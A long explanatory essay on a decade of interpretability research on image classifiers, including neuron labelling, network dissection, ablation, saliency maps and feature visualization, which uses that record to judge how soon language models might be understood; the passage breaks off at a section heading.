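# What a decade of research on image classifiers suggests about how soon language models will be understood

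## Image classifiers, language models and what it means to understand one

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. The field has studied image classifiers the longest. These are programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "fireboat" or "streetcar". Critics called them opaque when they took off in 2012 and 2013, and researchers have been trying to explain how they work internally ever since. From 2021 on, some of that effort moved to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text one fragment at a time. Nobody fully understands either kind of network. The history of image classifiers is one of the few sources of evidence for forecasting how long that will remain true of language models.

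### From pixels to a label

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic element is the neuron, or unit, a small formula that takes in several numbers and puts out one. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the products. Most image classifiers then replace a negative sum with zero, a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation.

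Take a neuron with three inputs and the weights 2.0, 0.5 and −1.5. If the inputs are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the activation is

(2.0 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.4) + (−1.5 × 0.2) = 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

If the inputs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the sum is −0.8 and the activation is 0. Real neurons have many more inputs and usually add a constant, but they work the same way. The weights can be interpreted only if we know what the inputs measure. If the first input measures how much a patch of the picture resembles a curve bending left, and the third how much it resembles a curve bending right, then this neuron detects left-bending curves.

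Researchers have studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, neuron by neuron more than any other image classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. These pass through 22 layers of weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to patches across the whole picture. The first layer has 64 neurons. Each takes in a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and the patch moves two pixels at a time, so every neuron produces a grid of 112 by 112 activations. Each later layer applies its own neurons to patches of the previous layer's grids. Over the course of the network, the grids shrink to 7 by 7, the number of neurons in a layer grows to 1,024, and each activation depends on a larger part of the picture.

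Neurons at different depths respond to different things. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The first layer contains mostly detectors for edges and colour contrasts. The third has detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves, and the fifth has detectors for boundaries between objects, spirals and eyes, as well as crude detectors for very small heads. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) covers later layers. It shows features that many labels share, such as leaves and water, in the middle layers, and features that correspond to the labels themselves in the last ones. The article describes one case as a sum in which windows, a crane and water add up to "fireboat".

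At the end, the network averages each of the last 1,024 grids into a single number, and a final layer turns these numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each label. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With only three labels and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent.

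The weights start out random. A training program runs labelled photographs through the network in batches, and after each batch it adjusts every weight in the direction that makes the correct labels a little more probable. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million weights, according to the layer table published by Szegedy and colleagues.

### From text to the next token

A language model solves a different problem by similar means. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need* and first tested on machine translation.

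The transformer begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a layer's work as one line:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update.

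Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the network computes shares that add up to 1, spread over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. As *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains, the network computes the shares anew for each input, and a mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones. Some models contain induction heads, attention components that work together to find earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieve information about the tokens that followed them. In the text "A B A B A", such a component might, at the final "A", give a share of 0.45 to each "B" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other positions. Most of what it adds to the vector at the final "A" then comes from the two "B" positions, which makes "B" more likely as the next token.

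A transformer's neurons are in the feed-forward update. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron computes an activation from the current vector, multiplies one fixed vector by that activation, and adds the result to the residual stream. In many recent models, the arithmetic differs slightly from the example above. A neuron applies a smooth variant of ReLU to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another weighted sum, so its activation can also be negative.

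After the last layer, a table of weights turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Training works as it does for pictures, except that the text itself supplies the label, which is the next token. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of such predictions during training in the trillions, and the number of weights in the billions or trillions.

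### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and record every activation. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Quanta Magazine likens this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode at each neuron, and adds that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

In one sense the weights predict everything a network does, since running it on an input yields its output. But that gives only one answer at a time, and it does not explain why the network gave that answer or show what it will do with a kind of input nobody has tested. Engineers can answer such questions about a bridge because they chose its parts for a purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of a neural network design the training and leave the mechanisms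 to emerge from it. Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard and a co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that it is like growing a tomato plant, because you can water it and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

The numbers in a network are hard to explain for several reasons. They carry no labels, and there are a great many connections. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. Some neurons also respond to several things that appear unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discuss it in *Zoom In* and call such neurons polysemantic. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Researchers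 disagree about how common the problem is. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, misread the best-known examples.

Experimental results can also be hard to interpret. Researchers can perform an ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. In some language models, other components then take over the missing part's job, so switching off an important part may have little effect. Researchers have also found strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, and then changed the fact by editing a different place.

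Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's internal parts compute. It is often compared to recovering readable source code from the compiled, machine-readable form of a program. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They judge success by whether someone who knows the mechanisms can predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

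### Four grades of understanding

That test is a severe one, and most published results meet something weaker. Four grades cover the range.

At grade 1, *a unit can be labelled*, which means that someone can state in a phrase what makes a neuron fire, and the phrase holds up on new inputs. The label names a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a reference to Colorado. Labels vary in quality. Olah and colleagues studied some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 at article length and others for a few minutes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues measured the difference between a correct label and a complete one in a large language model. Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. But when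 they switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they undid only 73% of the damage that could be undone, even for strong activations, where descriptions work best.

At grade 2, *a neuron's computation can be read from the weights.* An explanation at this grade covers which earlier neurons make the neuron respond as it does, and how. The object of study is a circuit, a set of neurons or features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues suggest testing whether someone understands a circuit by asking them to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

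Grade 3 means that *a whole behaviour, errors included, can be explained and predicted.* The explanation has to run from the input to the output, which the induction-head explanation does not. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that a full account of "A B A B A" would also have to cover how the model recognizes a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Errors are included because they are where a plausible explanation of a network most easily fails. For example, a picture of a baseball can change InceptionV1's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and someone who understood how it recognizes sharks would have predicted this.

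At grade 4, *the whole network is accounted for*. Every neuron and weight has a place in the explanation, or a measurement shows that it makes no difference. The measure for this grade is coverage, the share of a network's neurons, weights or behaviour that an explanation includes. For years, reaching this grade was the declared aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

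The curve detectors of InceptionV1 show how large the gap between neighbouring grades of understanding can be. These neurons, in the fifth layer, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Their label is among the best supported. Photographs that strongly activate the neurons contain such curves, and so do images synthesized to activate them. When Olah and colleagues rotated a picture, one neuron's activation gradually faded and the detector for the next angle became active.

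The weights support the label. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, simpler curve detector to a later one at the same angle. The positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative values or zeros around them. Weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative. The team then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following this scheme, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. That passes grade 2, but the team did not understand the role of many smaller weights and could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons.

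Understanding the curve detectors does not meet grade 3. They feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which feed many more layers before any label appears. Someone could understand the curve detectors completely and still not know why the network labeled a particular photograph a streetcar. The essay that presents the circuit says the work had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

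### What the vision record might say about language models

If the published record shows how quickly image classifiers passed these grades, that pace can be a starting point for estimating how soon language models will pass them. Forecasters call a set of past cases used this way a reference class. For example, a builder estimating how long a kitchen will take should first check how long other kitchens took, and only then consider what is special about this one. Image classifiers are an attractive reference class for language models because they are trained in a similar way, have a longer research record, and were studied by some of the same researchers.

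Some of the people who studied image classifiers went on to study language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the work on InceptionV1 that a group at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic, where the project turned to language in 2021. Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors, now studies the neurons of language models at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Vision's head start is less clear than this history suggests, because language-processing researchers had been publishing analyses of the insides of their own networks since 2016. Anyone making a forecast has to choose which of those dates to count from and allow for differences in size and task that may make the comparison unreliable.

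The record on image classifiers may also be unfinished. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still describes research on the main body of image classifiers as in its early stages and aimed mostly at the top layers. Cammarata, by contrast, reports mostly understanding a modernized version of InceptionV1. If the survey is closer to the truth, the years since 2012 are only a minimum for how long it takes to reach grade 4.

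## Whether single units in image classifiers mean anything, 2013 to 2017

The early complaints about opacity followed the success of AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers of weights that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Contestants trained their programs on 1.3 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.4% of test images, against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was "still little insight into the internal operation and behavior of these complex models". They called this lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory" because it left engineers to improve networks by trial and error.

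The following month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) went further in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and argued that a single neuron in the upper layers carries no more meaning than a random mixture of neurons. (The same paper introduced adversarial examples, which are images changed imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them.) If they were right, grade 1 would be worth little, because there would be as much reason to label any random mixture as to label a neuron.

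### Projecting activations back to pixels

Neurons in the first layer are easy to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. For the deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus built a "deconvnet", which runs the network's operations in reverse. They put a photograph through the network, picked one activation in one layer, and set every other activation in that layer to zero. They then used the deconvnet to trace that activation back down to the pixels.

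AlexNet's pooling steps keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and discard its position. The deconvnet records those positions during the forward pass and uses them to put each value back as it works back towards the image. It then applies ReLU and the layer's weights, flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating these steps layer by layer turns the values into pixels. They form a fragment of the photograph that highlights the structures that contributed most to the activation.

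Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of randomly selected neurons back onto the input pixels. The second layer responded to corners, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. For one fifth-layer neuron, the projections highlighted grass in the background of nine patches that otherwise seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across three test images, and a neuron's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region its projection had highlighted.

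The pictures also revealed problems in AlexNet's first two layers. Each first-layer neuron took in a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and the patches were spaced four pixels apart. Many of these neurons detected very coarse or very fine patterns, but few detected anything in between, and the wide spacing caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the patches to 7 by 7 pixels and the spacing to two. The error of a single network fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%. A combination of six networks reached 14.8%, then the best published result on that data set.

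Potts (2025) still cites this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* as a clear case of interpretability improving a model. But the new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the first-layer changes may not account for the whole gain. A researcher can also see that a patch size is wrong without knowing how the network recognizes anything.

### Neurons against random directions

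Szegedy and colleagues treated the activations of a layer as a list of numbers. A direction is a list of weights of the same length, and a picture's score along that direction is the weighted sum. Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that their activations for some picture are 3.0, 0.5 and 2.0. Along the random direction (0.6, −0.7, 0.4), the picture's score is

(0.6 × 3.0) + (−0.7 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 2.0) = 1.8 − 0.35 + 0.8 = 2.25.

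A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others. The picture's score along (1, 0, 0) is 3.0, the first neuron's activation.

The team took pictures that the network had not trained on and found those that scored highest for individual neurons and along random directions. They displayed these pictures in rows, one for each neuron or direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron's row contained digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's row contained digits with a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the rows for neurons and random directions also looked coherent. The team concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

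This evidence depended entirely on people's interpretation of images. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the captions themselves and had no score for comparing one row of images with another. For the digits, they showed four neurons and four random directions. The row captioned as a lower-left loop contained only 2s, so that direction might equally have been detecting the digit. The images that produce the strongest responses are also a tiny part of a network's input, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain the network's behaviour on the rest. Zeiler and Fergus had also interpreted their own images. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualization methods.

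There was nevertheless a mathematical reason to take the claim seriously. Suppose that one layer passes its weighted sums straight to the next, with no ReLU between them. One could then rotate the activations, which replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) writes this as

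f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and O is the rotation. The output is the same for every O, so nothing marks out the original neurons as special. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis: features have an incentive to line up with neurons, but no guarantee that they will. Only an experiment can settle whether they do.

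### Scoring a label

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) judged units by a score instead of by eye. They merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

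For each neuron, the team found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the area above that level. Then they compared the marked area with the area of each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them.

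Suppose a neuron marks 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 15,000, and 5,000 pixels are in both areas. Together the areas cover 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25. The team labelled each neuron with its best-matching concept and called the neuron a detector if the IoU was above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If the lamp neuron shared only 1,000 pixels with the lamps, it would score 1,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 0.042, and still pass, even though 90% of the pixels it marked were not lamps. The cut-off is low partly because a neuron marks only 0.5% of positions, so for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even a flawless neuron could score no more than about 0.1. Using a different cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method can also miss a meaningful neuron, because one that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary gets a low score.

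The team checked the automatic labels against human judgement on a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. People had already written short descriptions of its neurons, and raters confirmed these descriptions for 882 of the 1,376 neurons in the five convolutional layers. For those neurons, raters then judged whether the automatic label fitted the pictures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, gives the breakdown by type.

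| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable to raters | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 71% | 91% |

(The few material detectors are in the third column only.)

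Neurons in the higher layers tend to respond to objects rather than colours and textures, and the automatic labels also work best there. Across all five layers, raters accepted the automatic label for about 515 neurons, or 37% of the total. That percentage overstates how much of AlexNet the labels cover, because Network Dissection scores only convolutional neurons. It leaves out the sixth and seventh layers, which hold most of the network's weights and in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons in those two layers that respond to a variety of concepts. An image synthesized for one of them looked like a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub.

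### Rotating a layer

With a score in hand, Bau and colleagues could test the claim about random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer, which gave them 256 mixtures to score in the same way. A case with two neurons shows what a rotation does. If one neuron responds to lamps and the other to beds, a rotation by 45 degrees produces the directions

0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × bed and 0.71 × bed − 0.71 × lamp.

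Rotating the layer's activations loses no information, because the opposite rotation restores them. But the first new direction responds to both lamps and beds.

A full rotation reduced the number of concepts that had a detector by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. If neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures, a rotation would change which concepts had a detector but not how many did. In the longer study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A network can therefore work almost equally well whether or not its neurons have recognizable meanings.

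The same experiment showed how judging by eye can mislead. The pictures that most activated one of the random mixtures looked like a consistent set of heads, but over the whole data set the mixture matched heads less well than the best single neuron did.

The result refutes the claim about random mixtures but leaves open whether carefully chosen mixtures would be more meaningful than neurons. How well neurons align with concepts also depends on how a network is trained. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly.

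### Whether the network relies on its most selective neurons

A neuron can have an accurate label and still matter little to the network's answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked into this by ablation. They first measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of picture:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average for the other classes).

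A neuron with an average activation of 3.0 for dogs and 1.0 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that fires only for dogs has a selectivity of 1.

The team then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. The early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the highly selective neurons were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or searching for the input that activates a neuron most, "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity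 only for classes, and that the result might not hold for selectivity for features.

Some of the researchers behind Network Dissection replied within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's effect on overall accuracy, then measured the effect on each class. In a scene classifier, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so both groups' measurements can be correct.

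With only 200 test pictures per class, the largest of 365 losses will look large partly by chance. Removing random directions provides a check on this, and it caused smaller losses on particular classes than removing single neurons did. The team also used each neuron's overlap with visual concepts, and nothing else, to predict which class its removal would hurt most. These predictions were right 39% of the time on networks that had not been used to fit them.

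Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of neurons in VGG-16, a larger scene classifier. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely moved. When the team kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The pattern held across the other classes. This is strong evidence that the network relies mainly on a few neurons to recognize each class. It is weaker evidence for the neurons' labels, such as "snow", because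 the team chose the 20 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy, not by what they detect.

Ablation is also limited because it can show whether a trained network uses its selective neurons, but not whether the network needed to develop them, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. Their networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases did better without it. That weakens the case for studying neurons that favour a single class, but not the case for studying neurons like the snow detector. Snow appears in many kinds of scene, and Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that match concepts best are the ones that matter to many classes.

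### What later work supports

Later evidence goes against the claim that neurons are no better than random directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that individual neurons in separately trained networks match better than chance, which would not happen if the choice of directions were arbitrary. This was true even when the networks had different designs or were trained on different pictures. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites similar evidence that individual neurons in networks line up with responses recorded in brains.

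Szegedy and colleagues were closer to the truth in doubting that neurons are the natural units of meaning. Fong and Vedaldi found in *Net2Vec* (2018) that most concepts take several neurons to represent and that many neurons help to represent several concepts. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues grouped similar activations in an early layer of an image classifier to look for directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons. By an automated measure, the pictures that most activated these directions resembled one another more than those for single neurons did. The measure only roughly approximated human judgement, and matched it best in early layers. David Bau, who co-led Network Dissection, writes in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) that some neurons seem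 to encode specific concepts but that many others have no clear meaning.

Researchers now often look for better directions with sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on how interpretable those features are as inconclusive, with studies on both sides. In the paper's tests on image models, the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another. As of 2026, researchers still have no agreed way to score whether a direction means something to people.

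Between 2013 and 2017, researchers found accepted human descriptions for 64% of AlexNet's convolutional neurons and accepted automatic labels for 37%. Neither this work nor the ablation studies that followed until 2020 explained most of what the network's sixth and seventh layers do, or how neurons beyond the first layer compute their responses from the weights.

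## Heat maps and synthetic images, and the tests they later faced

A label for a neuron does not explain why a network classified a particular photograph as a streetcar. From 2013 on, many researchers tried to answer that question with saliency maps, heat maps meant to show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision. Others synthesized images to learn what a neuron or a class responds to. Both methods produce easy-to-read pictures, and both became widely used before anyone thoroughly tested whether the pictures accurately reflected how the network worked.

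### The gradient as a heat map

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes to one photograph it behaves almost like one:

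S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀.

Here I₀ is the photograph, S is the score for a label before softmax, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, which has one number for each colour of each pixel. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the streetcar score by 0.03, the gradient for that value is 3. For each pixel, the map shows the largest of the three colour gradients, ignoring sign. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients.

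The maps locate objects roughly. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. But a map can locate an object without showing what the network used to recognize it. For example, if a network recognized streetcars by their rails, a map that outlined the streetcar would be wrong.

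Gradient maps look noisy, and several variants try to reduce the noise. Guided Backpropagation, from 2014, builds on Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet and discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Another variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the photograph, then does much the same multiplication.

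### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where neurons respond to things like parts of objects but their grids still record where in the picture they respond. The method first gives each neuron a weight, which is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the neuron's activation, averaged over the grid. It then adds up the weighted activations at each position:

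heat at a position = ReLU(sum over neurons of weight × activation there).

Suppose that for the label "tiger cat" a neuron for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 and one for dog snouts has a weight of −0.4. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the heat is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −1.6, and the heat is 0 because negative sums are set to 0. The map therefore highlights the cat and leaves out the dog beside it. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions in AlexNet, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

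Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps more than most inventors of such methods. They showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. The team also covered patches of photographs and measured how much the classifier's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM heat was 0.254, better than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation but still weak.

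Grad-CAM also helped find a fault. The team used pictures from an image search to train a network to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on the test pictures. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

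### Scrambling the weights

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the last layer and working back toward the first. After each step they recomputed the heat maps.

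The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned about birds.

The methods that multiply the gradient by pixel values gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once when the comparison included positive and negative signs. The outline remained because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its product with any gradient is 0, and the digit shows up whatever the model's weights are.

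In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorized the labels of more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation maps for this network changed somewhat but still highlighted most of each digit. The team also showed that an edge detector, a classical formula that involves no network, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. They found a reason for this by analyzing a single-layer network, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. That pattern is constant in flat regions and changes at edges.

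These results also weaken some older evidence. A theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation seem to reconstruct part of the input picture. Some of the crisp detail in Zeiler and Fergus's projections may therefore come from the photographs and reveal little about the neurons. A trust study in the Grad-CAM paper has a similar weakness. Its 54 participants rated VGG-16 as more reliable than the less accurate AlexNet after seeing only Guided Backpropagation maps, which barely depend on the weights. The two networks differ in design, which alone can shape a map, so the participants may not have been responding to anything the networks had learned.

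Later work partly confirmed the verdict and partly disputed it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and produced different maps for random ones. A photograph with one prominent object may be a poor test, since a map of the object looks plausible whatever the network has learned. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, a problem no scrambling test removes.

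### Synthesizing an image for a neuron

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel in order to raise a score. Anyone who follows it for many small steps, with the network's weights fixed, ends up with an image that the network scores very highly. Erhan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier in the same paper as their saliency maps. They searched for the image I that maximizes

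S(I) − λ‖I‖².

The second term is a regularizer, a penalty that steers the search away from unwanted solutions, in this case images with extreme colours. ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the score rather than the probability, because the search can raise a label's probability just by lowering the scores of other labels. To visualize a neuron, researchers replace S with the neuron's activation, a method called feature visualization.

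Simple penalties on pixel values were not enough to produce recognizable images. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's score for "banana". They got recognizable bananas only after requiring the image to have statistics like those of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that without such constraints, the search finds noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but do not occur in real pictures. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. Part of the cause appears to be that pooling, and layers that move their patches several pixels at a time, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

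*Feature Visualization* groups the remedies into three families, all of which make the finished image depend partly on its makers' assumptions about pictures. Some researchers penalize or blur fine detail, which also suppresses genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The article's images come from 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. A third group constrains the search with a model trained on what real pictures look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it can be unclear whether a detail came from the classifier or from the added model.

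According to the article, optimizing an image to activate a neuron has an advantage over collecting the photographs that activate it most, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the dog's face, so they cannot show whether the neuron needs the eye or the face. A synthetic image might contain only the eye. The article came with images for every neuron in InceptionV1, which became a basic tool for researchers who later studied that network neuron by neuron.

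### Whether the images help people predict a neuron

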